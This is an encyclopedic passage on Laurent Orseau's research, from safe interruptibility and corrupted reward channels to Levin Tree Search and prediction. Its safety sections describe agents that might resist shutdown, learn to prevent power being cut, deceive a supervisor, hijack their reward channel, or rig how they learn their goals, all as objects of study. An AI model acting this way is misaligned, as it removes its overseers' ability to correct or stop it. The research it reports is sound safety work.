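### A universal agent that accepts interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong then turned to universal agents. AIXI was a poor candidate because Orseau had shown in 2010 that it may stop exploring too early, so they used Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which explores in bursts of random actions.

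They changed the agent so that it keeps to one policy between bursts, which simplifies the proof, and starts a burst at step $t$ with a probability of roughly $1/(2\sqrt t)$ instead of $1/t$. The more frequent bursts allow obedience to rise as $1 - 1/\log(t+1)$. The original frequency would have limited it to $1 - 1/\log\log t$, which they called "unsatisfyingly slow". Interruptions cut many bursts short, but infinitely many still run long enough to expose a wrong hypothesis about the environment. The agent therefore has the weak form of safe interruptibility in every computable deterministic environment.

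Orseau and Armstrong offered this as a counterexample to the argument, which they traced to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. The result shows that an agent with great ability to learn and plan need not resist. But nobody can run the agent in the proof, which was built specially for the purpose and meets only the weak standard. The result gives no reason to expect the same of a capable agent trained in another way.

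### Limits and objections

Orseau and Armstrong said it was unclear whether every algorithm could easily be made safely interruptible. They gave the example of policy search, which adjusts a policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action, so it has no single term to replace. They also left open whether the probability of obeying an interruption could approach 1 faster.

Scheduled interruptions are harder to handle. If people switch a robot off every night at 2 a.m., it should plan for that, perhaps by putting down whatever it is carrying. But a safely interruptible agent learns to act as if no interruption were coming. Orseau and Armstrong thought scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution.

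Readers raised further objections in a forum discussion of the paper. One thought that the method only removes a distraction during training, without making an AI indifferent to interruption or stopping it from learning about the button. This reader thought the harder problem was to design an interruption that the AI would not try to avoid. Another worried that if $\theta_t$ rises too quickly, the agent learns a biased picture of the world, and if it rises too slowly, people can't rely on the switch in an emergency. One author acknowledged in the thread that they were still working on this. They wanted $\theta_t$ to approach 1 so that the agent would obey in practice, but they had defined the property through optimality, which needs exploration.

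A third objection was that an AI that reasons about off switches in general might read the paper, guess that it has a switch it can't detect, and act against its makers first. The definition partly addresses this, since an agent that plans as if no one will interrupt it has no motive to act first. But the definition covers only interruptions that work through the agent's own policy. The agent would treat a person cutting the power as an ordinary event in the environment, and if that reduced its reward, it could learn to prevent it. The definition also gives the agent no reason to keep the button working.

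Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, called the paper groundbreaking and placed its subject within the larger problem of corrigibility, which is how to build an advanced agent that lets its makers correct their mistakes in building it. The paper deals with one part of that problem, which is that an agent could learn from past interruptions to resist correction.

In its announcement, the Future of Humanity Institute described correspondingly modest practical uses. For example, engineers training a Mars rover on Earth might repeatedly stop it at the edge of the test area and carry it back. Nobody will do that on Mars, so the rover should not learn to rely on it.

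### The "kill switch" headlines

Orseau and Armstrong assumed that a kill switch exists, rather than building one, and worked out how to keep its use from distorting what the agent learns. Newspapers and websites described something grander. The Christian Science Monitor's *How to stop robots from taking over* (2016) said that the world would need an AI kill switch. Myers (2016), in *Now scientists are building a 'kill switch' for Artificial Intelligence*, opened with science fiction about robot uprisings, and TechRadar's *Don't panic* promised a button to wind down a marching robot army.

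Orseau himself was much more cautious when he spoke to the BBC. He called the work one of the first steps and said that "no system is ever going to be foolproof", a remark Lange repeated in *This is how scientists are working to prevent a robot rebellion*. He also said it was "sane to be concerned" about AI, but that the state of knowledge did not yet require anyone to be worried, and that safety research should start before problems arise. Noel Sharkey, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, thought a program that could detect its own errors and stop itself would be even better, but he called that an enormous scientific challenge.

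By September 2026, developers of AI agents were planning for agents that might resist being shut down. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a commercial kill switch that its maker promises will work "even if the agent tries to evade it".

### Wrong rewards, side effects and learned goals

*Safely Interruptible Agents* assumed that the reward function was correct. Orseau's next safety paper, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), with Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna, Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, dropped that assumption. The program that scores the agent may have a bug, or the agent may deceive its supervisor or hijack the channel that carries the reward, as in the delusion box. The agent must pursue the true reward even though the reward it observes may be false. This is harder than coping with noise, because random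 errors average out over many observations, but the error from a sensor stuck at the maximum does not. A "no free lunch" theorem in the paper shows that the problem has no general solution without assumptions about the corruption. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns how good a state is only by visiting it, so it cannot check the reading from a broken sensor there. Feedback is safer if the agent can also learn about that state from elsewhere, through stories about good behaviour or a supervisor's judgements, and compare the reports, but reward corruption remains an open problem.

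*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike, Orseau and colleagues, turned several such problems into small test environments. As *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes them, the agent occupies one cell of a ten-by-ten grid, some cells hold obstacles, and the agent can only move left, right, up or down. In some of the tasks, the reward the agent sees differs from a hidden performance score that measures what its designers wanted. Leike and his co-authors conceded that this could seem unfair to the agent, but argued that the same mismatch is likely in real, safety-critical settings and that better algorithms can overcome it. They tested two deep-learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, and found that neither solved the tasks satisfactorily. One task tested safe interruptibility. The 2016 theory predicts that A2C, which learns on-policy, has a reason to avoid interruptions, and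 that Rainbow, which descends from Q-learning, does not. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) used the gridworlds again, with agents built on language models.

With Krakovna and others, Orseau also worked on side effects, the damage an agent does because its reward function doesn't penalise it. Their first measure, relative reachability (2018), penalises the agent for making states of the world harder to reach than if it had done nothing. It penalises breaking a vase more than moving it, since no later action can bring the intact vase back. But comparing with doing nothing can lead the agent to undo what it was rewarded for. For example, an agent might earn a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Had the agent done nothing, the vase would have broken, so after collecting its reward the agent may put the vase back on the belt to restore that outcome.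 The 2019 version removes this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, when the vase is already safe. In a 2020 paper, they instead rewarded the agent for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. This reward alone could lead the agent to stop a person from eating a meal, because a future task might need the food. The agent therefore gets credit only for tasks that would also have been possible under a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. No measure of side effects has since become standard.

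In the last of these papers, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), including Orseau and Legg, considered an agent that learns its reward function, which defines its goal, while pursuing it. Imagine a household robot that has to ask either Anne or Ben what to do, and already knows that Anne will say "cook" and Ben will say "clean". If cooking is easier, the robot asks Anne, which teaches it nothing but lets it choose its own goal. It might even make a detour to reach her, although it would have done better by both possible goals if it had started cooking without asking. Armstrong and his co-authors defined two properties that rule out such behaviour. A learning process is unriggable if no policy can shift, on average, the reward function the agent ends up with. It is uninfluenceable if the agent learns its reward function only by discovering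 facts about the environment that its own actions cannot change, such as what the household wanted before the robot asked. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Designers still have no standard way to guarantee either property in a large system.

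## Theory, search and prediction at DeepMind, 2016 to 2026

Alongside his safety research, Orseau kept working on universal agents and began a long series of papers on search algorithms. Both lines of research stem from problems he had encountered in Paris. He had proved in 2010 that AIXI can stop exploring too early, and in 2013 he had called Levin search barely practical.

### Exploring by guesswork

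One way for an agent to keep exploring is Thompson sampling, which means acting for a while on a randomly drawn guess about its environment. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, a paper Orseau and Hutter co-wrote, proved that this works when the agent keeps to each guess long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted reward. In every environment $\mu$ of a countable class, the agent's expected shortfall disappears:

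$$\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\big[V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^{\pi}(h_{<t})\big] \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

This is asymptotic optimality "in mean", which neither implies the weak standard nor follows from it. The agent may make bad mistakes forever, as long as their probability goes to zero. The agent fails the strong standard. In the paper's counterexample, a two-move detour gives no reward unless a hidden path has opened. The agent can never rule out that the path will open later, so it keeps trying the detour and loses a fixed amount each time.

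Thompson sampling can also lose more reward by exploring than it gains. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.99, one of a hundred others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Bayesian agent like AIXI chooses the 0.99 lever, while Thompson sampling tries about fifty levers before it finds the best one.

### Telling agents from devices

Critics of Orseau's 2012 framework had objected that it let any block of bits count as an agent. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a way to judge from behaviour alone. They started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its physical workings and explaining it by its beliefs and goals. In their version, a device is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent is something that acts, perhaps with occasional errors, to maximise a utility function. An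 observer who starts with even odds can then apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

$M_g$ is the probability of the observed outputs averaged over possible agents, and $M_d$ is the same probability averaged over possible devices. If goals predict the behaviour a hundred times better than mechanisms do, the system is about 99% likely to be an agent.

A falling stone is a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case. A neural network that plays Go is easier to describe as wanting to win than by listing its weights. The paper's experiments used a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Some paths looked more like those of a device reacting to the cell in front of it, and others more like those of an agent heading for a balloon. An agent could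 change its goal midway, as long as it did so rarely. Whether something is classed as an agent or a device depends on the observer's starting assumptions, including which goals the observer considers, and on how the observer counts computation. A device can contain a complete planning program, so an observer who ignores running time may see little difference between agents and devices.

### Levin Tree Search

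Orseau's search algorithms are for problems, such as puzzles, in which a single player makes moves whose results are certain. The possible sequences of moves form a tree rooted at the starting position, and expanding a node means generating the positions one move further on. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) introduced Levin Tree Search (LTS), which uses a policy to choose which node to expand next. Levi Lelis, a co-author, worked with Orseau on all the later versions.

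LTS always expands the waiting node $n$ with the lowest cost:

$$\mathrm{cost}(n)=\frac{d(n)+1}{\pi(n)}.$$

Here $d(n)$ is the node's depth, the number of moves from the root, and $\pi(n)$ is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to those moves. The formula's lowest value among solutions is also an upper limit on the number of nodes LTS expands before finding one. If a solution lies nine moves deep and the policy gives each right move a probability of 0.5, the limit is $10/0.5^9 = 5{,}120$ expansions. If the probability is 0.9, the limit drops to about 26.

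The proof uses the ratio of the number of nodes on the path to a node to that node's probability. Let $c$ be the lowest ratio of any solution. When LTS reaches that solution, no node expanded so far has a ratio above $c$, so the number of nodes on the path to any leaf of the searched tree is at most $c$ times that leaf's probability. Each node divides its probability among its children, so the leaves' probabilities add up to at most 1, and the paths together contain at most $c$ nodes.

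LTS penalises depth as well as low probability, because a search that always tried the most probable path first could run forever. If the policy gives a probability of 1/2 to entering an endless corridor with no side turnings, every node in the corridor also has a probability of 1/2, so such a search would never leave it to reach a solution with a probability of 1/4 elsewhere. The depth penalty comes from Levin search, which penalises candidate programs for their running time.

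Orseau and his co-authors tested LTS on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Their neural network policy solved about 65% of the levels when it played out a single sequence of moves, and all 1,000 when combined with LTS. LTS expanded 6.6 million nodes, about twice as many as LAMA, a leading general-purpose planner. Two levels accounted for about 3.9 million of these, and on the other 998 LTS needed fewer expansions than LAMA. LTS solutions averaged 40 moves, compared with 52 for LAMA.

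On the hard levels, the limit becomes too large to be useful if the policy gives a necessary move a probability close to 0. Mixing 1% random choice into the policy reduced the total to 5.0 million expansions. LTS also gains little when there are many solutions, because the limit depends only on the easiest one to find. The paper offers a second algorithm for such cases, LubyTS, which samples whole sequences of moves, but it solved at most about 90% of the Sokoban levels.

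### Adding a heuristic

LTS does not estimate how far a node is from a solution. In *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees*, Orseau and Lelis (2021) multiplied the cost by a heuristic factor $\eta(n)\ge 1$, which estimates how much the cost will grow by the time the search reaches a solution below $n$. In a tree with two equally likely moves at each node, a perfect heuristic reduces the search to the $d+1$ nodes on the path to a solution at depth $d$. A poor heuristic can make the search longer than it would be without one.

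They trained the policy and the heuristic by letting the program attempt a set of problems, learn from those it solved, and try again, with a larger search budget if necessary. The new algorithm did well on a sliding-tile puzzle, Sokoban and a puzzle from the game *The Witness*, while every other algorithm they tested did poorly on at least one of the three. They also proved that for any policy and any search algorithm, there are problems on which the algorithm must do nearly as much work as the LTS limit, so LTS leaves little room for improvement in general.

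That limit can also be a target for training the policy. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023), by Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, replaced the neural network with context models, simple predictors from data compression that use a few features of the current situation. The limit then becomes a convex function of the model's parameters, so training can't get stuck in a local optimum.

### Rerooting

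The probabilities along a path multiply, which makes long solutions slow to find. If a solution consists of two consecutive subtasks, each with ten moves, and every move has a probability of 0.5, the solution is 20 moves deep and the LTS limit is $21\times 2^{20}$, or about 22 million steps. A program that could detect when it had finished the first subtask could treat the second as a new, much smaller problem.

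Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, turned this idea into an algorithm called $\sqrt{\text{LTS}}$, pronounced "root-LTS". It behaves as if it started a separate LTS search from every node it visits. A rerooter gives each visited node $n_t$ a weight $w_t$, and the algorithm divides its effort among the searches in proportion to these weights. The cost of a node is now

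$$c(n)=\min_{n_t\prec n}\;\frac{1}{w_t}\sum_{n_t\prec n'\preceq n}\frac{1}{\pi(n'\mid n_t)}.$$

The minimum covers every earlier node $n_t$ on the path to $n$, and the sum covers the nodes after $n_t$, up to and including $n$. So each node gets the lowest value from any of the searches above it.

In the example, an ideal rerooter gives a weight of 1 to the start and the midpoint and 0 to everything else. Each subtask takes $2+4+\dots+2^{10}=2{,}046$ steps. Because the two searches share the effort equally, $\sqrt{\text{LTS}}$ reaches the solution within $1+2\times 2{,}046=4{,}093$ steps. Part of this gain comes from the sum in the formula, a tighter count than $(d+1)/\pi$, which alone would lower the limit for ordinary LTS to about 2.1 million steps. Rerooting accounts for the remaining factor of about 512.

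The general guarantee has the same form. For any division of the solution path into subtasks, the number of steps is at most about

$$\max_i\;\frac{w_{<T}}{w_{T_i}}\,c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of subtask $i$, $w_{T_i}$ is the weight of the node where it starts, and $w_{<T}$ is the total weight given out before the solution. The hardest subtask therefore sets the limit. The guarantee holds for the best possible division, and the algorithm doesn't have to know which one that is.

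In practice, rerooters also give weight to nodes that don't lead to a solution. Orseau and his co-authors imagined a tree 100 moves deep with 1,000 "clues" at depth 50, only one of which lies above the solution. Without the clues, a search might have to check $2^{100}$ endpoints, or about $10^{30}$. A search that finds all the clues and then explores below each one needs about $2\times 10^{18}$ steps. But if there are endlessly many clues of equal weight, $\sqrt{\text{LTS}}$ may never find the solution. Dividing each new weight by the total given out so far fixes this, and $\sqrt{\text{LTS}}$ then exceeds the ordinary LTS limit by no more than a logarithmic factor.

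A clue might be a box that has reached its target in Sokoban, or a promising lemma in automated theorem proving, which Orseau has also worked on. The paper left open how a program could learn a rerooter from data.

### Learning where to reroot

Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, took up that question in May 2026. The paper lists Orseau, its third author, at Google DeepMind in London. It proposes three rerooters:

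- The clustering rerooter groups positions that have many moves between them, such as all the positions within one room. A node's weight is 1 divided by the approximate size of its group, so the search favours regions it has only just entered.
- The heuristic rerooter uses a learned estimate $h$ of the distance to a solution. A node's weight is $\exp(-10\,h(n)/h(n_1))$, where $n_1$ is the root. A node with half the distance left gets a weight of about 0.007, and one with a tenth left gets about 0.37.
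- The hybrid rerooter adds the two weights together.

Adding two rerooters together can lower the limit on search steps far more than using either alone. Suppose a solution is 30 moves deep, each move has probability 1/2, and one rerooter marks the node after move 10 while another marks the node after move 20. Either rerooter alone gives a limit of about 4.2 million steps. Their sum marks both nodes, which lowers the limit to about 8,200.

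Tuero and his co-authors tested the rerooters on Sokoban and three other kinds of puzzle. In BoulderDash, the player collects diamonds to unlock an exit. In CraftWorld, the player turns raw materials into products, and making the wrong one can ruin the game. In a grid version of the travelling salesman problem, the player must visit every city without returning to one too soon. They compared the rerooters with ordinary LTS, weighted A* (which uses a heuristic but no policy) and two versions of a method from *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (2025). That method uses a neural network to generate intermediate positions and steers the policy toward them.

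Every program started with untrained networks and learned from the problems it solved. Training ended when the program solved 95% of a separate set of problems, or after about 278 hours of computing time. The table gives the average training time in hours, added up over all processor threads.

| Method | BoulderDash | CraftWorld | Sokoban | Travelling salesman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid rerooter | 8.5 | 48.5 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
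| Heuristic rerooter | 7.5 | 60.2 | 17.9 | 53.3 |
| Clustering rerooter | 32.6 | 257.2 | 34.9 | 13.9 |
| Subgoals with heuristic search | 35.1 | 153.5 | 38.2 | 7.2 |
| Subgoals with LTS | 104.2 | 278.1 | 69.8 | 41.3 |
| LTS | 278.1 | 277.9 | 29.9 | 226.2 |
| Weighted A* | 122.9 | 155.7 | 18.8 | 258.5 |

The hybrid rerooter was the fastest or close to it on every puzzle. The other two were less reliable. The clustering rerooter was slower than the better subgoal method on CraftWorld and the travelling salesman problem, and the heuristic rerooter took about seven times as long as that method on the travelling salesman problem.

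Faster training did not always produce the most efficient search. On new Sokoban levels, weighted A* needed 1,201 expansions on average and the hybrid 1,736. On new travelling salesman problems, the better subgoal method needed 46 and the hybrid 56. Tuero and colleagues attributed this to the lack of clear regions in these two puzzles. They found that about 17 moves cross the boundary of an average cluster in Sokoban and 35 in the travelling salesman problem, compared with 8 in the simplest version of BoulderDash.

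Rerooting helped most clearly when the researchers added dirt to BoulderDash levels, which doesn't change the task but multiplies the number of possible positions. With 20% dirt, the better subgoal method still solved all 10,000 training problems. With 30%, it solved only 11 before time ran out, probably because its network used its capacity to reproduce the dirt instead of the keys and diamonds. The hybrid finished training in about 17 hours with 30% dirt and 30 hours with 50%. The clustering rerooter solved only 605 problems with 50% dirt.

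### Guiding language models

Other researchers have applied the original LTS algorithm to language models, which already assign probabilities to what comes next. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts*, treated each step of a model's written reasoning as a move in a tree and used the model itself as the policy. Earlier methods queried the model a second time to rate each step. LTS doesn't need those extra queries because it can rank the steps by the probabilities the model has already computed.

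They compared LTS with a depth-first search that follows the best-looking step and backtracks only when that fails. On a test of logical deduction, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reached 70.4% accuracy with LTS and 49.0% with depth-first search. On block-stacking problems that needed 12 steps, it reached 6.5% and 0%. With all four small models, LTS did at least as well as depth-first search when the budget was large enough for depth-first search to finish every problem. At one smaller budget, on four-step stacking problems, depth-first search did slightly better because it reaches an answer sooner.

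The theoretical guarantee is weaker here than in a puzzle. The program samples at most three next steps at a time, so it may never generate the right one, and the guarantee covers only the branches it sampled. A puzzle program can also check whether it has reached a solution, but this program stops at the first complete answer. The guarantee therefore limits only how long the program takes to reach an answer, which may be wrong.

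### Prediction and compression

Orseau also worked on prediction with a group at DeepMind that included Hutter. Their work started from Solomonoff's theory, which links prediction to compression by giving more weight to shorter programs. In practice, arithmetic coding can turn any predictor into a compressor. A symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a symbol given a probability of 50% takes 1 bit and one given 99% takes about 0.015.

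In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2024), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, including Orseau, used large language models to compress data. DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had learned mainly from text, compressed image patches to about 43% of their original size and speech recordings to about 16%. The standard formats were less effective, with PNG compressing the images to about 59% and FLAC the speech to about 30%. These figures exclude the size of Chinchilla itself, which is far larger than the data it compressed. The result therefore shows how well the model predicts unfamiliar data, but does not make it a practical replacement for PNG.

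*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), by Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues including Orseau, tried to teach neural networks Solomonoff's method, which no computer can run exactly. The researchers generated random programs, ran them for a limited time and trained networks to predict their output. A network that predicted such data perfectly would compute the same kind of weighted average over programs that Solomonoff defined. Larger networks came closer to this, and what they learned carried over to other prediction tasks.

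In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), Genewein, Orseau and others used the same Bayesian view to explain what a prompt can do. They treated a trained network as a weighted mixture of the tasks in its training data, much as Solomonoff's predictor is a mixture of programs. A prompt acts as evidence that shifts the mixture toward some of the tasks. If a network has learned to predict tosses of coins with every possible bias, a prompt containing mostly heads can make it expect a coin that favours heads. But no sequence of tosses can make it expect one of two particular coins with equal probability, because more evidence only narrows its estimate around a single bias. Reaching such a target generally requires changing the network's weights.
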